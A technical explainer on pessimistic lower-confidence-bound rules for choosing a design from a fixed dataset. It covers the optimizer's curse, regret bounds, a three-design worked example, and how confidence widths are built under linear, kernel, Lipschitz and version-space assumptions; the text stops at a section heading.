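# Pessimistic lower-confidence-bound guarantees for offline design optimization

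## Choosing a design from a fixed dataset

Offline design optimization means choosing a new design, such as a protein, a material or a chip layout, using only a fixed set of past measurements. Researchers also call it offline model-based optimization, offline data-driven optimization or optimization from samples, and use it when new tests would be too expensive, slow or risky. The obvious method is to fit a model to the measurements and choose the design with the highest predicted score. A more cautious method, called pessimistic and adopted from reinforcement learning, subtracts a margin for possible error from each prediction and chooses the design with the highest resulting score, known as a lower confidence bound. A theorem shows that, under stated conditions, this design is not much worse than any design that the data cover well.

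Green fluorescent protein is a common test case, where the aim is to find a sequence that fluoresces more brightly. The protein is a chain of 237 amino acids, and each position can hold any of 20, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible chains of that length. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists a dataset of 56,086 variants. The optimizer gets only this dataset and, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task, returns one design or a small batch for final evaluation. No result comes back in time to correct the choice. Bayesian optimization and other online methods, by contrast, use some of their tests on designs they are unsure about, because a surprising result improves the model. Kim and colleagues call the offline case a "zero-round" version of active learning. Since no later choice can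 use the result, testing an uncertain design offline doesn't have this benefit and only adds the risk of picking a bad one.

The objective f(x) is the true score of a design x, here the brightness of the protein, with higher being better. The function f is unknown, but the dataset holds N designs xᵢ with recorded values yᵢ, each equal to f(xᵢ) plus any measurement noise. A surrogate f̂ is a model fitted to those records to predict f at any design, including ones nobody has made. The greedy rule chooses the design x̃ with the highest prediction f̂(x̃). *Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) describes the conventional procedure as choosing, from some class of functions, the one with the smallest squared error on the records, and then maximizing it. When the surrogate is a neural network, the second step is usually gradient ascent, which changes a design little by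 little in a direction that raises the prediction.

Regret measures a chosen design against a comparator, which is any fixed design or probability distribution over designs. It is the objective f at the comparator minus f at the chosen design. For a distribution, the comparator's objective is the average of f over designs drawn from it. Unless another comparator is named, it is the best possible design, written x⋆. A laboratory may care more about the best recorded design, meaning the design in the dataset with the highest true objective, because a method that cannot beat it has produced nothing the laboratory did not already have. Kuba and colleagues point out that theory does not make clear when existing methods beat even the best recorded design. With noisy measurements, it is also somewhat uncertain which recorded design is best, since the highest recorded value may be partly due to luck.

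### Why the greedy rule fails

The difficulty with the greedy rule is that it favors designs whose values the surrogate overestimates. Even when the predictions are right on average, some are too high and others too low. A design is more likely to have the highest prediction if its error is positive, and more likely still if that error is large. The chosen design therefore tends to perform worse than predicted. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, which is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions.

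Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turn the observation into a decomposition of regret. For a single choice it takes one line of algebra, adding and subtracting the two predictions:

f(x⋆) − f(x̃) = [f̂(x̃) − f(x̃)] + [f(x⋆) − f̂(x⋆)] + [f̂(x⋆) − f̂(x̃)]

The last bracket cannot be positive, because x̃ has the highest prediction. Dropping it shows that regret is at most the surrogate's overestimate at the chosen design plus its underestimate at the best design.

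The two remaining terms, the underestimate at x⋆ and the overestimate at x̃, have different averages over repetitions of the data collection. The best design x⋆ does not depend on the data, so if the surrogate's error at each fixed design averages to zero, the underestimate at x⋆ does too. This argument fails for x̃, which is chosen using the data. The greedy rule favors designs whose predictions were raised by noise, so the overestimate at x̃ has a positive average. Jin and colleagues call this overestimate the spurious correlation and the underestimate at x⋆ the intrinsic uncertainty.

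In one example of this overestimate, every option has a true value of zero, and the surrogate is the average of each option's measurements. If the noise in each measurement is Gaussian with variance 1, the error for an option measured n times has variance 1/n. The optimizer picks the option with the highest average, so the overestimate is the largest of these errors. With one measurement per option, it averages about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise for 100 options and about 3.9 for 10,000. Measuring each of the 100 options 100 times reduces it to 0.25.

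Uneven measurement reverses much of this reduction in overestimation. If the laboratory measures 99 of the 100 options 100 times each and the last one only once, the expected overestimate for the selected option rises from 0.25 to about 0.54. The option measured once is no better than the rest, but it has the highest recorded value roughly 40% of the time, and in those cases that value is too high by nearly one standard deviation. One such option is enough to cause this increase, and real datasets contain many options with few measurements.

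Real options also differ in quality, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overestimate for the best-measured of K candidates as (1 − h²)·σ·κ, where σ is the spread of the measured values, κ is the expected maximum of K standard Gaussian draws, and h² is the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences in quality. The overestimate shrinks as h² rises, from σ·κ when the spread is all noise, as in the example of equal options, to zero when it is all signal.

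But overestimation doesn't always cause regret. If all the designs are equally good, the greedy rule has no regret whichever one it picks, even though its prediction is wrong. (The bracketed term dropped from the bound is negative here and cancels the overestimate.) To show that the greedy rule does harm, we need a case where noise makes it pick a design that is actually worse.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the greedy rule, which picks the option with the highest recorded average, fails even on favorable data. One good option always yields 1/2, while many poor options each yield 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the measurements are of the good option, and a few are of poor ones, perhaps one each. If enough poor options are measured, one will probably yield 1. Its recorded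 average is then 1, so the greedy rule prefers it to an option that has yielded 1/2 hundreds of times.

Their Proposition 1 makes this exact. For any ε below 0.3 and any dataset of N ≥ 500 measurements, there is a problem in which the best option receives at least 1/1.1 of the measurements on average, about 91%, and the greedy rule still has expected regret of at least ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a regret near 0.3 is large. The proof uses slightly different payoffs from the illustration:

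- There are N³ options. The best one always pays 2ε, and each of the others pays 2.1ε or 0 with equal chance, which makes it worse by 0.95ε on average.
- The inferior options share about 9% of the measurements among so many that, with probability at least 0.998, none of them receives more than one.
- With probability at least 0.996, they receive at least 0.04N measurements between them, which is 20 when N is 500.
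- The greedy rule goes wrong as soon as one of those measurements shows 2.1ε. The chance that all 20 show 0 is about one in a million.

Together, these imply that the greedy rule picks an inferior option at least 98% of the time and loses at least 0.9ε in expectation. Rescaling ε gives the proposition.

Design problems have far more options than measurements, as does the construction, where the number of options grows as the cube of the number of measurements. For N = 500 the proof needs 125 million options; the fluorescence task has 10³⁰⁸ possible designs and 56,086 records. The greedy rule would recover with more data if the list of options were fixed and each option received a steady share of the measurements, because every average would become accurate. Design problems differ from the construction in the kind of error. Most designs have no measurement, so the surrogate's value there is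 an extrapolation rather than an average of a few measurements, and there is no reason for its error to average to zero. Kuba and colleagues describe the extreme case, a surrogate that matches every record and takes random values everywhere else. Its maximizer may well be an unmeasured design whose true value is very low but whose random prediction happened to be high.

The effect also appears in ordinary engineering. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lets optimizers search for aircraft wings using a fast learned surrogate, then checks some of the proposals in a computationally intensive flow simulation. These checks make the setting only partly offline, but they allow predictions to be compared with outcomes. In one run, the search raised the predicted lift-to-drag ratio from 32.76 to 35.70, while the simulated ratio rose from 32.06 to 33.15, a little over a third of the predicted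 gain. In another, the prediction rose from 18.30 to 19.08, but the simulated value fell from 16.04 to 15.74. The study picked out these runs for discussion, and in a third the same surrogate stayed within 0.5% of the simulation. The curse is therefore only a tendency, and its strength depends on where the search goes.

Building a better surrogate and checking it on held-out data is of limited help, because a held-out test measures the average error over designs like those in the dataset, while the greedy rule depends on the error at one unusual design. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which examines how researchers estimate the gains from decision rules fitted to data, finds that neither accuracy, stability or calibration nor a separate evaluation model trained on held-out data is enough to rule out spurious gains, even when the data come from a randomized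 trial. Using a simpler model does not solve the problem, which may be worse for linear and logistic regression than for more flexible methods.

Qian and colleagues review results by Balkanski and coauthors on families of functions that are hard to optimize from a fixed set of samples. These functions are easy to optimize with queries, and a moderate number of samples is enough to learn them with small average error. For one family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm using polynomially many samples can guarantee getting closer than about 1/2 to the minimum, which is hardly better than guessing. The samples determine the function almost everywhere, but they miss the part that shows where the optimum lies. This limit applies to every rule for choosing a design, including pessimistic ones. Without further assumptions, no rule can guarantee small regret against the best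 possible design, so a guarantee has to state which comparators it holds for.

### Design as one-step reinforcement learning

Both the decomposition and the failure instance come from papers about offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose good behavior from a log of past behavior. The standard model there is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent finds itself in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and moves it to a new state, and this goes on for a number of steps called the horizon. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Design optimization is the special case with one state and one step: the action is the design, the reward is its measured score, and a policy is just a probability distribution over designs. In reinforcement learning this case is called a multi-armed bandit, and both Jin and colleagues and Rashidinejad and colleagues use it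 to introduce their general results. (A contextual bandit lies in between. It also has one step, but *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes how the agent first observes something about its current environment. A laboratory with one fixed target has no such context.)

Design is the special case with only one step, which makes the analysis much simpler. Over a longer horizon, the value of an action includes the value of everything that may follow it, a recursion known as the Bellman equation. The learner must therefore estimate where each action leads, and an error at a late step spreads back to earlier ones. Jin and colleagues define the surrogate's error as its difference from a Bellman target, the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. With one step there is no next state, so the target is f(x), the error is f(x)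 − f̂(x), and the sum over steps in their bounds has a single term. The conditions that reinforcement learning theory places on transitions and Bellman targets do not apply to design.

The guarantees still depend on how the data were collected. Jin and colleagues let the experimenter choose each action in any way, even based on earlier results, provided that the outcome depends on the past only through the action taken. This suits laboratories, which rarely pick their variants at random. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is simpler to analyze but further from laboratory practice. Thin coverage also remains a problem, and the enormous number of possible designs makes it worse.

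Pessimism became established in offline reinforcement learning in 2020. Yu et al. and Kidambi et al. built it into learned models of the environment, Kumar et al. built it into learned estimates of value, and all three methods did well in experiments. At the end of that year, Jin et al. proved a general guarantee for a penalty that is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign reversed. In March 2021, Rashidinejad et al. analyzed how well the lower-confidence-bound rule performs on data ranging from near-expert choices to broad coverage, starting with the bandit setting, which design optimization shares.

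## The guarantee and its proof

The pessimistic rule subtracts a confidence width Γ(x) from each prediction, which gives L(x) = f̂(x) − Γ(x), and chooses the design x̂ with the highest L. The theorem assumes that the width bounds the surrogate's error, |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ Γ(x), at every design x. It then follows that, for every comparator x_c,

f(x̂) ≥ L(x̂) ≥ L(x_c) ≥ f(x_c) − 2Γ(x_c).

In other words, the regret against x_c is at most 2Γ(x_c). The proof takes the inequalities from left to right:

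1. The surrogate overestimates f at x̂ by at most Γ(x̂). Subtracting Γ(x̂) from the prediction therefore brings it down to f(x̂) or lower, so f(x̂) ≥ L(x̂).
2. No design has a higher L than x̂, so L(x̂) ≥ L(x_c).
3. The surrogate underestimates f at x_c by at most Γ(x_c), so f̂(x_c) ≥ f(x_c) − Γ(x_c). Subtracting Γ(x_c) from both sides gives L(x_c) ≥ f(x_c) − 2Γ(x_c).

One of the two widths in the result allows for an underestimate at the comparator, and the other is the margin that the rule subtracts. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced without further assumptions. Suppose x_c has a true value of 0.8, a prediction of 0.6 and a width of 0.2, so L(x_c) = 0.4. If a second design has a true value of 0.4 and a width of zero, the two lower bounds tie. The rule may then choose the second design and lose 0.4, which is 2Γ(x_c).

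Jin and colleagues reach the same result through their decomposition of regret, which holds for L just as it does for f̂:

f(x⋆) − f(x̂) = [L(x̂) − f(x̂)] + [f(x⋆) − L(x⋆)] + [L(x⋆) − L(x̂)]

The first bracket, which was the greedy rule's overestimate, is at most zero here because L never exceeds f. The middle bracket lies between 0 and 2Γ(x⋆), and the last is at most zero because x̂ maximizes L. Their Theorem 4.2 covers decisions over many steps and bounds regret by twice the expected sum of the widths along the optimal policy's path. With one state and one step, the bound is 2Γ(x⋆).

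Since the rule makes no use of the comparator, the inequality holds for all comparators at once, including ones that nobody can identify. The strongest version takes the best of them:

f(x̂) ≥ max over x of [f(x) − 2Γ(x)]

A design contributes to this maximum if it is good and its width is small. For example, let x_γ be the best recorded design whose width is at most some tolerance γ. Then f(x̂) ≥ f(x_γ) − 2γ, so the chosen design is nearly as good as the best well-covered design in the dataset. The laboratory doesn't have to know x_γ or choose γ. If the comparator is a probability distribution, the bound is the average of f(x) − 2Γ(x) over designs drawn from it. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so a distribution never gives a stronger guarantee than the best single design it contains.

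*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* observes that the rule competes with any covered policy, regardless of how well that policy performs.

 The comparator in that 2025 analysis can therefore be a mediocre design, in which case the guarantee promises little more than a mediocre result.

When there are too many designs to check, the search for x̂ may return a design x′ that does not have the highest L. By the second step of the proof, the bound still holds for x′ against every comparator whose L is no higher than L(x′). A search that starts from a recorded design and accepts only changes that raise L therefore keeps the guarantee against its starting point.

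### Widths from measurement counts

With noisy data, a useful width can satisfy the theorem's assumption only with high probability. The usual requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the surrogate's error stays within Γ(x) at all designs at once, for a small δ such as 0.05. Jin and colleagues call a Γ that meets this requirement an uncertainty quantifier. When the error stays within Γ, L is a valid lower bound. If δ = 0.05 and the data collection were repeated many times, the whole chain of inequalities would hold for every comparator in at least 95% of the repetitions, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the rest.

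The lower bounds must hold at all designs at once because the rule picks the design with the highest L. If each of 1,000 lower bounds had a 5% chance of being too high, 50 would be too high on average. The rule would tend to pick a design with one of those bounds, so the optimizer's curse would apply to the lower bounds as it does to predictions.

The simplest valid width is for a list of k designs whose measurements are independent and lie between 0 and 1, with the sample mean of each design as the surrogate. Let N(x) be the number of measurements of x. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the chance of a large error:

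P(|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2·N(x)·t²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/k and solving for t gives the count-based width, where log is the natural logarithm:

Γ(x) = √(log(2k/δ) / (2N(x)))

Each design then has at most a δ/k chance of an error larger than its width. By the union bound, the chance that any of the k designs has such an error is at most the sum of these chances, which is δ. Rashidinejad and colleagues use this width in their bandit algorithm, which applies the pessimistic rule to sample means. The algorithm gives any design with no measurements a mean of 0 and a width of 1.

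Quadrupling the number of measurements halves the width. The number of designs matters much less, because the width depends on it only through a logarithm. With δ = 0.05, a design with 400 measurements has a width of 0.077 if there are three designs on the list and 0.152 if there are three million.

### An example with three designs

Suppose a laboratory has measurements of three designs and sets δ to 0.05, so that log(2k/δ) = log 120, or about 4.79. The table includes the true values, but the laboratory doesn't know them.

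| Design | True value f | Measurements | Sample mean f̂ | Width Γ | Lower bound L | f − 2Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.61 | 0.077 | 0.533 | 0.445 |
| B | 0.75 | 25 | 0.72 | 0.309 | 0.411 | 0.131 |
| C | 0.40 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.094 | −0.144 | −1.788 |

The sample means are off by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.55. Each error is within its width, so the theorem applies to this dataset. The greedy rule picks C, which has the highest sample mean and the lowest true value. The pessimistic rule picks A, whose true value is 0.20 higher than C's but 0.15 lower than B's.

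The theorem bounds the regret against A by 2 × 0.077, or about 0.155, and the actual regret is zero. Against B, the bound is 0.619 and the actual regret is 0.15. The bound against C is 2.19, which is uninformative because every score lies between 0 and 1. A has the largest entry in the last column, so the theorem guarantees a true value of at least 0.445.

The pessimistic rule ranks B below A because B has too few measurements. If B's sample mean stayed at 0.72, it would need 69 measurements instead of 25 for its lower bound to exceed A's. The greedy rule correctly ranks B above A and errs only because of C. If C's two measurements had averaged less than 0.72, the greedy rule would have chosen B and done better than the pessimistic rule. Whether protection against designs like C is worth occasionally missing one like B depends on the problem, and the theorem doesn't settle it.

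### Where the bound must be valid and where it must be tight

The first step of the proof uses the assumption about errors to limit overestimates at x̂. Since x̂ could be any design, this limit must hold everywhere. The third step uses the assumption to limit underestimates, but only at the comparator, x_c. L must therefore be a valid lower bound at every design, but it needs to be close to f only at x_c.

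Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a version of the theorem, their equation 25, that makes this plain. It starts from any valid lower bound and never mentions a surrogate or a width:

f(x_c) − f(x̂) ≤ f(x_c) − L(x_c)

This follows from the first two steps of the proof alone. The regret is at most the gap between the comparator's true value and its lower bound, and that gap is at most 2Γ(x_c). In the example, the gap is 0.067 for A (less than half of 2Γ) and 0.339 for B (a little over half), because the sample means happened to be close to the true values. The laboratory can compute 2Γ but not the gap, which depends on f.

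Changing the width at C shows the difference between validity and tightness. If the laboratory replaced 1.094 with 100, the rule would still choose A, and the bounds against A and B would stay the same. If it used 0.3, which is less than the actual error of 0.55, the rule would choose C and report a lower bound of 0.65 for a design worth 0.40. A single invalid width can therefore invalidate the result, even at a design of no interest. Any width of at least 0.55 would prevent this by keeping L(C) at or below C's true value of 0.40, which is less than L(A).

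The greedy rule's guarantee has an additional term. A similar argument gives f(x̃) ≥ f̂(x̃) − Γ(x̃) ≥ f̂(x_c) − Γ(x̃) ≥ f(x_c) − Γ(x_c) − Γ(x̃), so its regret is at most Γ(x_c) + Γ(x̃). In the example, this bound is 1.17 against A, and almost all of it comes from the width of C. We can't know which design the greedy rule will pick before seeing the data, so a guarantee stated in advance has to allow for the largest width on the list. Jiang and Xie describe this as depending on the worst estimation error across all the options. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) conclude in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that a naive method may need a dataset informative about every policy before it can guarantee a near-optimal choice.

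When all the widths are equal, subtracting them leaves the ranking unchanged. Both rules then choose the same design, and the two bounds agree. Pessimism helps only when the data are more informative about some designs than about others.

The extra term in the greedy rule's guarantee can correspond to actual regret, although a weaker guarantee does not by itself mean worse performance. In the failure instance of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the greedy rule nearly always picks an inferior option. Suppose there are 500 measurements, 125 million options and δ = 1/500, and the best option gets its expected share of about 455 measurements. Its width is then 0.17, while an option measured once has a width of 3.6. The best option's lower bound is 2ε − 0.17. An inferior option measured once has a lower bound of at most 2.1ε − 3.6, and an unmeasured option has a lower bound of −1. The pessimistic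 rule therefore picks the best option and has no regret, although the theorem alone would allow a regret of up to 0.34.

Jin and colleagues call this dependence on the best design alone an oracle property. The bound shrinks with the number of measurements of x⋆ as fast as it would if the analyst had known from the start which design to study. Many measurements of poor designs therefore do not weaken the bound, and the chosen design can be much better than a typical one in the dataset.

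The distinction between validity and tightness also applies to decisions with many steps. For these, Jiang and Xie build a lower bound from all the value functions that fit the data well enough. For the bound to be valid, the class of functions they search must contain the true value function of every candidate policy. A stronger condition on the class makes the bound tight, and it has to hold only for the comparator.

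According to Qian and colleagues, offline optimization can succeed if the learned model is accurate along the path the optimizer visits. The pessimistic theorem instead allows the model to be very inaccurate along that path, provided that the width is large enough to cover the error. This condition is easier to satisfy with poor data, but it makes the width, rather than the model, the hard part to get right. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, which also obtains bounds that depend on how well the data cover the comparator, cautions that pessimism may have no special role in offline optimization.

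 Even so, that 2022 paper finds pessimism an effective way to get guarantees of this kind.

### The regret bound and the certified floor

The chain of inequalities gives two guarantees. The regret bound, 2Γ(x_c), limits how much worse the chosen design can be than another design, x_c. The certified floor, L(x̂), is a lower bound on the chosen design's true value, provided that L is valid.

The regret bound is mainly useful for understanding how much data a problem needs. Under the independent draws that Rashidinejad and colleagues assume, each of the N measurements has probability μ(x_c) of being of the comparator, so the expected number of measurements of x_c is Nμ(x_c). If N is at least 8·log(1/δ)/μ(x_c), the actual number is at least half of that, except with probability δ. Substituting this count into the width gives

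f(x_c) − f(x̂) ≤ 2√(log(2k/δ) / (N·μ(x_c)))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ allows for errors larger than the widths and the other for an unusually low count. The quantity 1/μ(x_c) is a simple coverage coefficient: a comparator that makes up 1% of the data needs 100 times as many measurements in total as one that makes up all of it. For the expected regret, the paper sets δ to 1/N and adds the small contribution from the cases where the guarantee fails, in which the regret is at most 1. A laboratory that already has its dataset should use the actual counts, since allowing for a count of half the expected number makes the bound larger by a factor of √2 when the comparator has its expected share.

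The laboratory cannot evaluate the regret bound against the best possible design, because it doesn't know which design that is and so can't compute its width. It can compute 2Γ for a comparator x_c that it names, but this only bounds the difference between two unknown values. To get a guaranteed score from that bound, the laboratory would need to know f(x_c).

The laboratory can compute the floor without any of this, from A's sample mean, A's measurement count, k and δ. In the example the floor is 0.533, which is higher than the 0.445 that the theorem guarantees with its best comparator. In general, the floor is at least as high as the theorem's guarantee, because L(x̂) lies between f(x̂) and f(x_c) − 2Γ(x_c) in the chain for every x_c.

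Each design has its own floor, and the pessimistic rule chooses the design with the highest one. The greedy rule chooses C, whose floor is −0.144, so it has no useful guarantee. The assumption about errors cannot justify a floor above L(x̂) for any design, because it allows f to equal L everywhere, in which case no design is worth more than L(x̂). Buckman and colleagues describe the principle as choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world, which here is f = L. A higher floor would require more data, a smaller valid width or some knowledge about f that rules this case out.

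A high floor and low regret do not imply each other. A's floor of 0.533 is close to its true value of 0.60, but B's true value is 0.15 higher. Conversely, if every design with many measurements scored about 0.1, the pessimistic rule could match the best of them and still have a floor below 0.1.

The floor limits regret when the objective has a known maximum. In the example, A's floor is 0.533 and scores cannot exceed 1, so no design can be better than A by more than 0.467. This limit is smaller than the 0.619 that the theorem gives against B, and the laboratory can compute it without knowing any of the true values.

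## Constructing a lower bound that can be proved

The count-based width is useless for designs without measurements, which include almost every possible protein. To bound f for these designs, we need an assumption that connects their values to those of measured designs. Four assumptions are common: f is linear in known features, has a small norm in a function space defined by a kernel, changes no faster than a known rate, or belongs to a known class of functions. Each gives a formula for the lower bound L that depends on something the measurements cannot determine, such as the size of the coefficients or the maximum rate of change.

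### Linear models

Suppose every design has a known vector φ(x) of d features, and f(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ⋆ for some unknown coefficients θ⋆. For a protein, the features might record which amino acid sits at each position, in which case the model adds up a separate contribution from each position. Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimize the squared error on the records plus λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. The solution is

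θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)yᵢ, where Λ = λI + Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ,

and Jin and colleagues combine it with the width

Γ(x) = β·√(φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x)).

The matrix Λ records how much data there is in each direction of the feature space, so the square root is small when many measured designs share the features of x. If every design has its own indicator feature, the square root is 1/√(N(x) + λ), where N(x) is the number of measurements of x. It then shrinks as N(x) grows, as the count-based width does.

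The multiplier β depends on the noise and on the size of the coefficients. Assume that each measurement error ηᵢ is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the earlier measurements were. Assume also that θ⋆ has length at most B, and set λ = 1. Substituting yᵢ = φ(xᵢ)ᵀθ⋆ + ηᵢ into the solution gives

θ̂ − θ⋆ = Λ⁻¹Z − Λ⁻¹θ⋆, where Z = Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)ηᵢ.

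The surrogate's error at x is the product of φ(x) with this vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √(φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x)) times the sum of √(ZᵀΛ⁻¹Z) and √(θ⋆ᵀΛ⁻¹θ⋆). The coefficient term is at most B. For the noise term, *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and adding the two terms gives

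β = σ√(2 log(√det(Λ)/δ)) + B.

The proof of the noise bound fixes a vector ν and considers the quantity exp(νᵀZ/σ − ½νᵀ(Λ − I)ν). Its expected value is at most 1 because, under the sub-Gaussian assumption, a new measurement cannot raise it on average. Averaging over ν drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution keeps the expected value at or below 1 and turns the quantity into exp(ZᵀΛ⁻¹Z/(2σ²))/√det(Λ). By Markov's inequality, the averaged quantity exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

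Suppose σ = 0.5, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, and a laboratory has measured designs with features (1, 0, 0) 399 times and (0, 1, 0) 24 times. Then det(Λ) = 400 × 25 = 10,000 and β = 2.95. The width is 0.15 at the first kind of design and 0.59 at the second. A design with features (0.71, 0.71, 0) has a width of 0.43, although the laboratory has not measured one. At (0, 0, 1), a direction with no data, the width is 2.95, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1.

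If feature vectors have length at most 1, det(Λ) is at most (1 + N/d)ᵈ, so β grows roughly as √d. In Jin and colleagues' main theorem for linear models, β grows as d. The extra factor of √d arises because they estimate later rewards from the same data, and they remove it by splitting the dataset. A design problem has no later rewards, so β grows as √d without splitting. With an indicator for each of the 20 amino acids at each of the 237 positions of the fluorescent protein, d is 4,740, and for 56,086 records β can still be as high as 110σ + B. The laboratory can compute det(Λ) from its own designs, and it will be much smaller than the upper bound if the variants differ at only a few positions.

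The bound fails when f is not linear in the features. Suppose two substitutions each raise brightness by 0.1 on their own but together stop the protein from folding. An additive model trained on single mutants predicts a gain of 0.2 for the double mutant. As measurements of the single mutants accumulate, the width for the double mutant shrinks toward zero, so the lower bound approaches this wrong prediction. If f differs from a linear function by at most ε at every design, adding ε(1 + √N·√(φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x))) to the width makes the bound valid again, but this requires knowing ε.

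### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of designs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel c(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two designs, usually higher for similar ones. Let C be the matrix of covariances among the recorded designs, c(x) the vector of covariances between x and each of them, and y the vector of recorded values. With a prior mean of zero and Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior mean and variance are

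f̂(x) = c(x)ᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹y and s(x)² = c(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹c(x).

The lower bound is L(x) = f̂(x) − β·s(x). This is ridge regression with features that the kernel defines implicitly, possibly infinitely many of them. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for a fixed f, so the standard theorem does not treat f as random. It assumes that f belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that are linear in those implicit features, and that its norm there is at most B. The norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel leads one to expect. Repeating the linear argument with λ = σ² gives

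β = B + √(2γ + 2 log(1/δ)), where γ = ½ log det(I + C/σ²).

The quantity γ is the information gain, which measures how much the records would reveal about f if f were drawn from the Gaussian process. It takes the place of dimension. Jin and colleagues prove a version that uses the largest information gain any N designs could have, so β can be computed before seeing the data. A laboratory that has a dataset can use the γ of that dataset, which is never larger. For γ = 20, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, β is 9.8, far above the roughly 2 used for ordinary error bars.

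How fast β grows depends on the kernel. In Jin and colleagues' results, it grows only as a power of log N for very smooth kernels, whose eigenvalues decay exponentially. For rougher kernels, it grows as a power of N. If the eigenvalues decay as 1/j² and designs have 10 coordinates, the exponent is 11/24. A hundredfold increase in data then raises β by a factor of 8.3, which offsets most of the tenfold reduction one would hope for in s(x).

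The weak point is B, because the data cannot rule out a large value. A function with a tall, narrow spike between the recorded designs fits the data as well as a smooth function does, but has a much larger norm. The posterior standard deviation s(x) does not reveal this problem either. For a fixed kernel and noise level, it depends on the measurement locations but not on the recorded values, so it is the same whether those values agree with the model or contradict it. In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, Guo (2026) chooses actions using the posterior mean minus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation, and calls this score a decision rule that is a valid lower confidence bound only under the corresponding statistical assumptions.

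### Lipschitz functions

A weaker assumption is that f is Lipschitz with constant K, meaning that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for every pair of designs. If the measurements have no noise, each record implies f(x) ≥ yᵢ − K‖x − xᵢ‖, and the highest of these limits is

L(x) = maxᵢ [yᵢ − K‖x − xᵢ‖].

This bound holds with certainty, so δ is zero. It is also the highest bound the assumption allows, because L changes no faster than K and passes through every record, so the true objective could be L. If the nearest record to a comparator x_c is at distance r and has value yᵢ, then f(x_c) is at most yᵢ + Kr and L(x_c) is at least yᵢ − Kr. The regret against x_c is therefore at most 2Kr.

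Noisy records need a correction, because the maximum tends to pick out values that are too high by chance. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, subtracting σ√(2 log(N/δ)) from every yᵢ puts all the corrected values at or below the true values simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The Lipschitz condition then extends the lower bound to every design. For 56,086 records and δ = 0.05, the correction is 5.3σ, and it does not depend on the number of possible designs.

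The constant K is harder to justify. It must be at least the steepest slope between any two noiseless records, but no dataset gives an upper limit. For example, two records with equal scores have a slope of zero between them, even if f changes steeply between those points. In some problems, the correct K makes the bound useless. A single substitution can eliminate a protein's fluorescence, so if distance is the number of substitutions, K must be at least the full brightness of the original. The lower bound then falls to zero one substitution away from the brightest record.

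### Version spaces

All three assumptions limit f to some class of functions. The version-space method works directly with such a class, F. It keeps every function in F whose average squared error on the records is within ε of the best fit, and takes the lowest value that any of them gives at x:

L(x) = min {g(x) : g in F, error(g) ≤ min error + ε}.

If f is one of the surviving functions, L(x) cannot exceed f(x) at any design. Validity therefore requires that F contain f and that ε be large enough to keep it. For a finite class and sub-Gaussian noise, ε = 2σ² log(|F|/δ)/N is enough. If another function g in F is higher than f by Δᵢ at xᵢ, the total squared error of f exceeds that of g by Σᵢ(2ηᵢΔᵢ − Δᵢ²). The first term is noise and the second favors f, so the sum exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t/(2σ²)). A union bound over F then gives this value of ε.

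With a million functions and δ = 0.05, a function survives if its total squared error is within 33.6σ² of the best. A wrong function that differs from f only at one design typically survives if its error at that design is less than about 5.8σ/√n, where n is the number of measurements there. At a design without measurements, only the choice of F limits how low L can be.

In the one-step case, Jiang and Xie use this construction to derive a regret bound proportional to √(C·log(|F|/δ)/N), where C is a coverage coefficient for the comparator. The size of the class enters through its logarithm, so the threshold grows slowly as the class gets richer. But a richer class can still make the lower bound L uninformative. If F contains functions that match every record and take any value elsewhere, L at an unmeasured design is the lowest possible score.

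Computing the minimum can also be a problem, because a search that misses the lowest surviving function returns a value that is too high and may not be a lower bound. Jiang and Xie replace the constraint with a penalty on poor fit. In the one-step case, we can minimize g(x) + τ·(error(g) − min error − ε) over all of F. For any τ ≥ 0, the exact minimum is at most L(x), because the penalty is zero or negative for every surviving function. A badly chosen τ therefore only loosens the bound, but an incomplete minimization can still invalidate it.

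### Why one event must cover every design

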